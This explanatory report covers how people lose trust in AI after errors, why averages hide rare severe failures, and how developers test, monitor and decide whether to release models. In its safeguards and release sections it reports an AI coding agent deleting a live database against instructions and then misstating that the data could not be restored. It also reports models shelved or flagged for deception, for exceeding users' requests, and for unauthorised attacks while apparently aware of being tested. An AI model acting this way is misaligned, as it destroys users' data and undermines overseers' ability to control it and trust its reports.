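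A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so any error looks like proof of a basic defect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) calls this the "perfect automation schema". Dietvorst and colleagues' data support it only in part. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly, and it ranked 6. They also expected a human to get 17 right, and humans got 2, so they overestimated humans by a larger factor than the model.

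The main result is solid, with a few weak spots. In the smaller airline experiment, the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers counted only people who had seen the model win (p = 0.11). The effect held up in a larger version with 1,036 people, which they ran partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. But the model's errors were ordinary, such as placing a student 20 percentiles too high. The experiments show that people lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after seeing errors in general, but they don't show whether strange or severe errors make that loss even greater.

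### Hoping for a perfect answer

Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed a different explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 people. They found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

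An inconsistent forecaster is more attractive when each extra unit of error adds less annoyance than the last. Suppose a person's annoyance equals the square root of the error. A model that is always off by 9 causes an annoyance of 3 every time. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 18 the other half has the same average error, but causes an average annoyance of only about 2.1. The person would still prefer the human if the bad forecasts were off by 24, although the human's average error would then be 12.

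People behaved roughly this way in the experiments. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of being perfect than to upgrade to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. When the researchers made outcomes harder to predict, participants relied more on themselves, even though the algorithm always used the best possible strategy and even when they recognised that it was better on average. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, people stuck with their own forecasts when they learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal, although they believed it would outperform them.

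Diminishing sensitivity can explain why people reject a tool that is often slightly wrong, but not why they would reject one that is nearly always right and occasionally terrible. If anything, it predicts that they would like such a tool, because it offers a high chance of a perfect answer and they would discount the size of its worst errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* summarises the research by suggesting that computers' errors "seem more pronounced on the very rare occasions they occur", which is closer to the 2015 finding than to diminishing sensitivity.

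The errors in these studies were distances from a correct number, and they cost participants small amounts of money. People may be much more sensitive to the size of an error when a large error could injure someone.

### Expecting machines to make severe errors

People may also distrust AI because of beliefs they hold before they see it fail. Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, propose that people expect AI to make fewer errors than humans but to be worse at avoiding severe ones. For example, a person who gets a sum wrong is usually close, while a computer may be off by any amount. People who think this way will expect a large error from AI to be as likely as a small one.

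The researchers showed participants two lines on a graph. One represented a surgeon who made many errors, most of them minor, and the other a surgeon who made fewer errors, with severe ones about as common as minor ones. Most participants thought the second line better described a robot surgeon (p = 0.002). A version about drivers and driverless cars gave the same result (p = 0.005). In effect, participants saw humans as similar to Tool A from the first section and AI as similar to Tool B.

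In a later study, participants imagined going to an emergency room with stomach pain. Those told that they needed an X-ray and that only minor errors were possible had no clear preference between a human and an AI. Those told that they needed their appendix removed and that severe errors were possible preferred a human surgeon. This fits the theory, but an operation differs from an X-ray in many ways besides how severe the errors can be. A study about deliveries gave weaker support. Its participants were more reluctant to use AI for an expensive package than for a cheap one (p = 0.047).

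This belief most directly explains why average accuracy may not reassure people, because someone who holds it can accept that an AI is more accurate and still refuse to use it. The studies show that many people hold the belief, but not that it is correct. Some AI tools do have worse rare failures than the people they replace, but others may not, and only data on a particular tool's severe errors can show whether it does.

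### Errors that look strange

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) compared people's reactions when a train's obstacle detector missed a distant figure behind a bush and when it missed someone standing in plain view. In each of three experiments, 33 people watched sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, with red highlights marking everyone a simulated AI had detected. Participants then rated the AI from 0 to 100.

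In the first experiment, sequences with no misses scored 95 on average. Those with plausible misses, where the person was relatively hard to see, scored 66, and those with implausible misses scored 54. Missing someone who was hard to see therefore lowered the average score by 29 points, and missing someone obvious lowered it by another 12.

The danger of a miss affected ratings more than its strangeness did. When the AI plausibly missed someone because they were hard to see, the average rating was 36 if the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. For people on the tracks close to the train, plausible misses were rated lower than implausible ones (36 against 45), although Müller did not test that difference. At all other positions, implausible misses were rated lower.

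Participants also rated whole sequences lower than the average of the ten images in them. When the misses were implausible, the images averaged 69 but the sequence scored 54. This pattern recurred in all three experiments and is the clearest experimental example of a few bad moments outweighing a good average. Giving the worst moments more weight may be rational, because a detector that misses someone in three images out of ten may miss them just when the train needs to brake.

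Participants paid attention to danger even though Müller had told them that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Müller treats this as a mismatch with the assigned task, but someone deciding whether a train is safe should care about danger. The experiments have more serious limits. Obvious misses tended to involve people closer to the train, and often people the AI had already detected and then lost, so they differed from other misses in more than their oddness. The participants were not railway or AI experts, and the researcher created the errors by hand.

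Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, separated strangeness from usefulness more carefully. They took real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot, and paired answers that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. To illustrate, they describe someone who asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while advice on baby food is useless and bizarre.

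About 450 current or expecting parents saw the more reasonable mistakes, and about 450 others saw the less reasonable ones. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second (p = 0.005). Trust fell 75% further after the less reasonable mistakes. In the first group, 3.3% actually used the chatbot, compared with 1.3% in the second, but that is only about 15 people and 6 people.

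A newer experiment found much less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward each time it produced the right diagram.

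More failures lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.16). Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would lower bids more, and that this gap would widen as failures increased. The gap did not widen (p = 0.73).

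Their last prediction was that failing on easy diagrams would lower bids at least as much as two extra failures on hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents. This held for three easy failures against five hard ones, but narrowly failed for one against three. The successful result is weak evidence because two extra failures lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. That is less than the margin, so the prediction could hold even if difficulty made no difference.

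Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study may even have reacted too little to errors. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, each use was worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five failures in ten. Bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. One possible reason is that participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so the demonstration showed them only part of what they needed to know.

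The two results may differ because a failed simple diagram doesn't look strange the way baby food advice does. People expect software to fail at some things, but an answer to the wrong question suggests the chatbot did not understand at all. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is a guess.

People may also react more strongly to invented information than to ordinary mistakes. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people short conversations in which a chatbot made an error, apologised and corrected it. Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it had invented a research citation than after it had given the wrong time for a booking (p = 0.0016). But their answers about whether they would be angry or stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly between error types (p = 0.08). The study used one example of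 each error and measured what people said they would do. People can also easily blame a wrong booking time on time zones, which might explain the difference in trust even if they don't particularly dislike invented information.

### When suspicion spreads

An AI's failure can also damage the reputation of other AI systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies of AI in government services such as benefits and policing, with 3,724 participants. They found that people generalise more widely from an AI's failure than from a human's. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, found the same pattern in four experiments. They attribute it to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

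It is partly sensible to judge other AI systems by one system's failure, because copies of a model share the same faults and different companies' models often make the same mistakes. But people go too far if they hold a chatbot's invented citation against a system that reads X-rays, which may use entirely different technology. The belief that AI can't learn from its mistakes is less accurate. A chatbot may not learn from a correction during a conversation, but its developer can retrain it.

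### People who prefer algorithms

People aren't always suspicious of algorithms at first. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report six experiments in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, so someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also point out that distrust of algorithms became received wisdom through anecdotes, decades before anyone tested it. Tests then gave mixed results. For example, people preferred friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes.

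In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves. People may start with high expectations of algorithms and lose them when they see errors. If so, most users of a very accurate tool would keep their initial trust for a long time, which matters when its failures are rare but severe.

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of right and wrong predictions and attributed them to an AI, a human or a random device. Better track records raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. If people learn less from an AI's record than from a human's, they should also be slower to give up on a failing AI, which is the opposite of what the 2015 experiments suggest.

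Small changes can weaken people's aversion to algorithms that make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) found that people judged an algorithm's errors much less harshly when told that algorithms normally make the decision in question. This suggests that some of the harshness comes from AI being new to a job and may fade as its use becomes normal. Neither change makes an algorithm safer, so a company could use both to make people comfortable with a tool they should distrust.

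### When a single failure is strong evidence

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish between rejecting an algorithm known to perform better than humans and preferring humans without clear evidence of which is better. Only the first is plainly a mistake. Users of a new tool usually lack clear evidence, so they can learn a lot from one strange failure.

Suppose a pharmacist thinks there is a 90% chance that a new tool is steady, meaning that it fails on easy questions 0.01% of the time. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it is erratic and fails on them 1% of the time. Both kinds of tool do equally well on hard questions, so their average accuracy differs by less than one percentage point. Then the tool gets the first easy question she asks wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, gives the chance that it is erratic:

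(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.92

One failure on an easy question has raised the chance that the pharmacist's tool is erratic from 10% to about 92%. An erratic tool is 100 times as likely as the other kind to fail on an easy question, so the failure multiplies the odds that hers is erratic by 100. She should now expect it to fail on about 0.9% of easy questions, up from 0.1%. A failure on a hard question would not have changed the odds, because both kinds of tool fail on hard questions equally often.

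Correct answers to easy questions carry much less information, because both tools nearly always give them. It takes about 460 of them to cancel out one failure. If the pharmacist had already seen 500 correct answers to easy questions when the failure came, the chance that the tool is erratic would be only about 7%. This also helps explain Slovic's observation about trains and reactors. People have seen many safe train journeys, so one crash changes their beliefs little, but they have no such record for an unfamiliar technology.

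How much one failure should change the pharmacist's estimate depends on their assumptions. If an erratic tool failed on only 0.05% of easy questions, one failure would raise the chance that the tool is erratic from 10% to just 36%. Learning that a tool is erratic is also not enough reason to drop it. If the alternative is a tired colleague who gets 2% of easy questions wrong, the tool is still better unless its errors are more harmful. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were justified in lowering their opinion of the model, but they should not have dropped it, since their own predictions were worse.

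A tool that fails on easy questions isn't necessarily bad at hard ones, although that is usually a fair guess about people, because someone who can't add probably can't do algebra. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics questions to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did worse than people on the questions people found easy. A question's difficulty for people did not predict whether the chatbot would get it right. Participants nevertheless lowered their expectations of the chatbot more when they saw it fail on an easy question than on a hard one.

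Giving the AI a human manner seems to encourage this. In another of their experiments, the best policy was to use the AI for some tasks and people for others. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants wrongly chose it for every task, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

### When the news selects the failures

The pharmacist's reasoning works because she asked one question and saw what happened. Someone who reads about a bizarre failure in the news can't reason the same way, because journalists and social media users may have picked it from a huge number of answers. Over a million easy questions a day, a steady tool will fail about 100 times and an erratic one about 10,000 times, so either will produce a strange example for an article.

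The table shows what a reader should believe after learning only that at least one failure occurred, starting from the pharmacist's 10%:

| Easy questions searched for failures | Chance a steady tool fails at least once | Chance an erratic tool fails at least once | Updated chance that the tool is erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 15% |
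| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10% |

By the last row, the story is worthless as evidence about which kind of tool it is. Readers who react as though they had seen the failure themselves will overestimate the risk, possibly by a lot. They would learn much more from the number of failures and the number of questions people asked.

The parents in the Dewey experiment were in a similar position, because the researchers chose failures to show them even though most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. A parent who gave up on it after seeing those examples was probably making a mistake, though giving up could have been reasonable if the chatbot had failed on the first question they asked it themselves.

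Selective reporting matters less for the rarest failures. Suppose a well-built tool makes a certain fatal error once in a billion uses, a badly built one makes it once in ten million, and there is initially a 10% chance that the tool is badly built. If the error occurs within the first million uses, that chance rises to about 91%, even if journalists searched all of those uses to find it. A news report therefore counts strongly against a tool when a well-built one would almost certainly not have produced such a failure by now, and only weakly when it would have.

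## How do companies decide that a tool is good enough to release?

A company typically tests a new AI tool on a benchmark, calculates an overall score, and compares it with the score of its previous model, a rival or human workers. It then sets a threshold, adds safeguards, releases the tool and monitors it. Large developers also use evidence other than scores. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists outside research, expert advice and monitoring of released models among the sources that inform its risk assessments. But a company can lose information about rare failures at any of these steps, even if it is looking for them.

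### Choosing a benchmark

Companies have good reasons to start with a model's average score. A benchmark with fixed questions and known answers costs little to run, and anyone can use it to compare models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) separates three purposes that people often confuse: checking that a change hasn't broken a model, ranking models, and measuring how far the field has come. An average works well for the first. If a model's score drops 20 points after its developer changes the training data, something has gone wrong, even if the benchmark is a poor measure of the model's ability. Deciding whether to release a model is harder, because the decision can depend on failures that barely change the average.

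Suppose the developer of Tool B, which makes one severe error in every 20,000 answers, tests it on 1,000 exam questions. The tool will score about 99.5% and has a 95% chance of making no severe errors in the test. The real chance is probably higher, because exam writers prefer clear questions with one right answer, and severe errors may be more likely when a pharmacist types something vague or leaves out the patient's age.

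Benchmark designers can make this worse by favoring hard questions. According to El Filali and Bedar, Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, considers a benchmark dead if the best model scores 80% on it at release. Hard questions are useful for ranking because easy ones don't separate strong models. But a test made up only of hard questions can't reveal the failures on easy ones that show a tool is erratic.

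Errors in the answer key can also hide dangerous failures. If 30 of the 1,000 official answers are wrong, Tool B will appear to make about 35 mistakes, but about 30 of those answers will be right. Staff who review the failures will get used to blaming the key, which makes it easier to dismiss the one answer that was dangerous. And if a tool gives the same wrong answer as the key, the test counts it as correct.

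Google complained that Oumi's test of AI Overviews relied on some wrong answer keys and asked questions unlike those most people search for. The test used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has checked answers. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Google's Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points on the two versions. That suggests that wrong keys explain at most about a third of the 9% error rate in Oumi's test. It doesn't address the complaint about the choice of questions.

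### Computing and comparing scores

Oumi's 91% also measures less than it seems to. Press accounts mention 4,326 searches, but Webb's breakdown covers only 1,609 summaries, because Oumi left out summaries with links that didn't lead to a passage it could find. The other summaries may have been more or less accurate. A summary counted as correct if it answered the question, even if it also said something false. The summaries made about three claims each, so if the question was when a drug was approved, a summary that gave the right year and the wrong maximum dose would have passed.

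Oumi checked those other claims too, but only against the linked passages, and found that the passages supported 67% of claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reported a much better result for Google. It split summaries for trending searches into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The pages contradicted about 4% of the claims and did not address the other 7%. Part of the gap between the studies is probably due to method, since Xu and colleagues compared claims with the text of whole pages. The studies also used different questions. An unsupported claim may still be true, and neither study graded how much harm a false one could do. Oumi also sells software for checking AI answers, so it has a financial interest in finding errors.

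Both studies used AI models to grade the claims, as companies often do when they have too many answers for people to read. Oumi's staff checked their graders by hand on small samples, one of which had 25 summaries. That may be enough to estimate an average near 90%, but it is far too little to find rare failures. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, then over 100,000 answers from Tool B it would flag about 1,000 good ones along with, at best, the five severe errors.

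The next step is usually to compare the score with the previous model's. Webb did this for 158 questions that Oumi could assess under both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight questions. On the same questions, the share of summaries that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The widely reported rise in correct but unsupported answers, from 37% to 56%, matches this small comparison, where both figures are percentages of all answers, not just the correct ones.

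An update can improve a tool's score while making the tool more harmful. Suppose an update to Tool B reduces minor errors from 500 to 400 per 100,000 answers but increases severe errors from five to eight. Accuracy rises from 99.495% to 99.592%, but expected harm also rises, from 1,500 to 2,000. A company that releases every version that scores better than the last would release this one.

### Turning percentages into numbers of people

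The number of wrong summaries Google shows depends on how many searches produce a summary at all. Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending searches from a US location between March and April 2026, and 13.7% of them produced one. The table applies Oumi's 9% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year:

| Share of searches that show a summary | Wrong summaries a year | Wrong summaries an hour |
|---|---|---|
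| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50%, the share implied by Chandler's total | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7%, as Xu and colleagues found | 62 billion | 7 million |

The lowest row may be too low, because trending searches are often just names or events. Questions produced a summary 64.7% of the time and other searches 9.5% of the time, so fewer than 8% of the trending searches were questions. But if those rates hold for searches in general, half of all searches would show a summary only if about 73% were questions, so the larger totals look too high.

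Even the lowest total doesn't measure how much harm the summaries do. If one wrong summary in 10,000 could injure someone, there would be about 6 million dangerous summaries a year, compared with about 6,000 if the rate were one in 10 million. The 91% score doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, though a release decision ought to depend heavily on it.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Even if ChatGPT had failed all 1.2 million people in the first group, it could still have served 99.85% of its weekly users well.

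For these users, OpenAI tested an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm rather than relying on an overall average. It reported that the model responded as intended in 91% of them, up from 77%. The failure rate in ordinary use was probably lower than 9%, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty. An estimate that ChatGPT failed 108,000 people a week, which is 9% of 1.2 million, would therefore probably be too high.

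### Setting a threshold

A company has to decide how bad the errors are before it can tell whether 91% accuracy is high enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, puts severity first and reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. One patient's fatal overdose falls far below the threshold, so whether such an error should stop a release depends on that other work.

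Smaller companies often have to guess. The owner of one software firm tried several AI systems for customer support, which handled even hard cases well but gave some badly wrong answers. The owner doubted that an error rate of 5%, or even 1%, would be acceptable, because an angry customer might warn ten other people off the product. The owner guessed that a support bot might need an error rate of 0.01% before customers preferred it to staff who are wrong 1% of the time.

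That hundredfold gap is speculation, and it is a much stricter standard than most people set in surveys. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, for instance, most people chose the human or the algorithm based on which was more accurate. But the owner had a good reason to hold the bot to a stricter standard than the staff. If the staff's mistakes are mostly small and some of the bot's are nonsense that drives customers away, the bot can cost the firm more even at the same error rate.

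Companies also argue that strict thresholds have a drawback, because people go without a useful tool while the company keeps testing it. This can be a strong argument. Suppose Tool B would take over a million questions a day from the pharmacists in the first section. Their expected harm is 3,400 units per 100,000 questions and Tool B's is 1,500, so each day of delay adds 19,000 units of expected harm.

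But a delay can also gain more than it loses. If ten more days of work removed all of Tool B's severe errors, the delay would lose 190,000 units and the fix would then save 10,000 a day, so the company would make up the loss in 19 days. The case for waiting is weaker if the extra work might find nothing. It is stronger if people already have a tool that is nearly as good, as they usually do when a company is replacing last season's model.

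### Adding safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a warning. The Decoder notes that Google puts the line "AI responses may include mistakes" under every AI-generated search answer. Because the line is the same under every answer, it can't help anyone decide which ones to check. Google also withholds summaries from some searches. Xu and colleagues report that the company says it does so for sensitive or dangerous topics, and shows summaries only when it has "high confidence" in their quality. This could prevent many severe errors without changing the average much, but Google doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders can't easily tell how well it works. (Warnings don't necessarily protect the company either. A German court held Google liable for false summaries in June 2026, as Bonk (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.)

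New York City relied on warnings for its MyCity chatbot, which it launched in October 2023 to help business owners follow the law. In March 2024, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that the chatbot was telling employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and the mayor, Eric Adams, argued that developers have to put a technology into real use to find its faults.

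That argument is reasonable for rare faults, but this chatbot gave wrong answers to basic questions about well-known rules. A lawyer with a few dozen test questions would probably have found the errors in an afternoon. Users couldn't easily catch them, because people ask an official chatbot about the law when they don't know it.

Companies often cite human review as a stronger safeguard. Review works well when people can recognise a mistake quickly and nothing happens until they approve the output. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Duolingo, a language-learning company whose experts might pick the best three of ten sentences that a model writes for a lesson. The seven they reject do no harm. Review is harder for a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a motion, because an invented citation looks like a real one. The lawyer has to check every citation and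 argument, which can take up all the time the tool saved.

Reviewing each action is even harder with agents, which may act before anyone looks. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Although he had repeatedly told it not to make changes, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

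Replit's remedy makes failures less severe rather than less frequent. An agent that can reach only a practice copy may delete databases as often as before, but the customer's data will survive. A change like this isn't reflected in average accuracy, even though it may improve safety more than a gain of several points on a benchmark would.

Tests before release can easily miss rare, severe failures. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents by simulating conversations in batches of 100, which takes less than ten minutes. The screen has caught problems such as agents failing to use their tools properly. A batch has a 63% chance of including a failure that happens in 1% of conversations, but only a 0.5% chance of including one that happens once in 20,000. Nubank also replaces any tool that would change real records with a stand-in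 that returns made-up results. This protects customers during the test, but it doesn't show what a wrong action would do to a real account. The paper acknowledges this gap, and Nubank uses the simulations only to decide what to try with live customers.

### Releasing and monitoring

Adams's argument is much stronger for failures that happen once in a million uses, which a company may have no practical way to find except by letting people use the tool. But the users then bear the harm. At a million questions a day, Tool B would make about 700 severe errors in the two weeks its developer might need to notice a pattern and fix it. If the developer began with 1% of users, there would be about seven, which may be too few for anyone to spot the pattern, especially since users often don't know that an answer was wrong.

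*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Researchers take real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off at a certain point. They then have the new model write the next reply and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they measure the same thing in real use to check the forecast.

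This largely solves the problem of unrepresentative questions, because the questions come from users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's forecast got the direction of change right 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is far better than guessing, but a company that knows a failure will become more common may still not know whether it will affect ten people or ten thousand. The method also can't show what people will try with a more capable model or how a long task would have ended, because it relies on old conversations and generates only a single new reply.

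Outsiders mostly can't repeat this work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the most informative evidence often depends on private conversations that only the developer can see. Monitoring is also expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used. A company under pressure to cut costs could save a lot by monitoring less, and its benchmark scores would stay the same.

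### Deciding not to release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it went beyond users' requests without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

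Persistence can raise an agent's average performance while making rare severe failures more likely. An agent that keeps trying will finish more tasks, so it will probably do better on a benchmark that counts them. It may also be more likely to get around a restriction that it should have respected. A company that looked only at completion rates could easily have judged GPT-6.1 Astra an improvement.

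Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI made the decision just before its annual event for developers and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, a rival. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for accepting this harm to its business but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone, because competitors may be less careful. OpenAI says independent groups test its models, review its methods and offer expert judgment. This can inform the company's decision about whether to release a model, but OpenAI still makes that decision itself.

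OpenAI's release standard still allows some models with worrying behaviour. The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September, although the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI responded with stronger protections, including an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. Later that month, Jackson reports, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use. Such awareness can also make good test results less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

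### Deciding before building

Cancelling a finished model wastes most of the money that went into it. Saxena and colleagues propose asking much earlier whether a tool is likely to be good enough. They studied 774 AI applications, including 261 cases of harm, and drew up seven grids for teams to fill in before writing any code. Each three-by-three grid uses colour to mark the riskier combinations.

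One grid compares how often users expect errors with how much error the task can tolerate. A brainstorming tool scores well on both, since users expect odd suggestions and may even like them. Another grid compares the tool's expected performance with the severity of its errors, and a third compares how easily people can detect errors with how much effort fixing them takes. If the tool needs to perform better than its data allows, the team should change the idea or drop it.

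A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps child welfare staff decide which reports of abuse to investigate. A false alarm could help to separate a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death, so the tool needs excellent performance. That is unlikely because it learns from patchy public records. The county's later tool, Hello Baby, uses similar records to decide which parents of newborns to offer extra support. Parents can say no, and every family can get basic services whatever the tool predicts. Moderate performance is enough for Hello Baby because its mistakes do much less damage.

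The grids would probably have flagged New York's chatbot too. People expect a city's official advice to be right, the law leaves little room for error, and a shop owner can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. The grids give a less clear answer for a tool like Tool B. Saxena and colleagues accept that rare but severe errors might be tolerable, but a three-step scale can't distinguish one severe error in 20,000 uses from one in 20 million. The grid for detecting errors is more useful here, because it calls for much stronger safeguards when severe errors are hard to notice, however rare they are. There is still little evidence for the method, because the case studies look back at projects whose results the researchers already knew, and it is much easier to put a tool in the red square after it has failed.

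## Which tests reveal rare or erratic failures, and how much testing is enough?

A benchmark normally gives a tool only one attempt at each task. By running the same tasks several times, a developer can see whether the same ones fail each time. Rewording the tasks or breaking a connection shows whether small disturbances cause new failures. But finding failures that happen once in 100,000 uses takes either a huge number of trials or an assumption that replaces some of them.

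### Running the same task again

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails the same tenth of them, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task on each attempt. If each task is run only once, their scores look the same.

One way to separate them is pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes in every one of k runs. If p is the agent's chance of completing a particular task, then

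pass^k = the average of p^k over all tasks

The consistent agent's pass^k is 90% however many runs there are. The inconsistent agent's is 0.9^5, or 59%, over five runs, and 35% over ten. Developers often report pass@k instead, which is the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k runs. On that measure the inconsistent agent looks better, with 99.999% over five runs against the consistent agent's 90%. Pass@k is a fair measure if something can check the attempts and keep a good one, as a proof checker does in mathematics. It is misleading for an agent that issues refunds, because only the first attempt counts.

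Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure called outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The consistent agent therefore gets 1, and the inconsistent agent, which succeeds 90% of the time on each task, gets (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

| | Consistent agent | Inconsistent agent |
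|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A small number of runs makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is, because it will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck. Over five runs, the inconsistent agent would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, an early version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail. The preprint's consistency figures are therefore too low.

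Outcome consistency also does not measure whether the outcomes are good. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists the 2024 model with an accuracy of 20.5% on a customer-service benchmark and an outcome consistency of 0.76. The model would have scored about 0.48 over five runs if it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time. Consistent failures are easier to plan around, but a model that fails about four in five tasks is still not much use to customers.

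### Rewording, faults and stated confidence

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues change something that shouldn't matter and compare accuracy before and after:

robustness = accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1

An agent that completes 90% of tasks in their original wording and 81% after rewording scores 0.90 (81/90). The researchers calculate this ratio for rewordings ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"), for faults such as a search that times out, and for changes in the agent's environment, such as a new date format in a database.

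The ratio compares two averages, so it can miss failures that shift from some tasks to others. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1, even though twenty customers would have had a different result if they had worded their requests differently.

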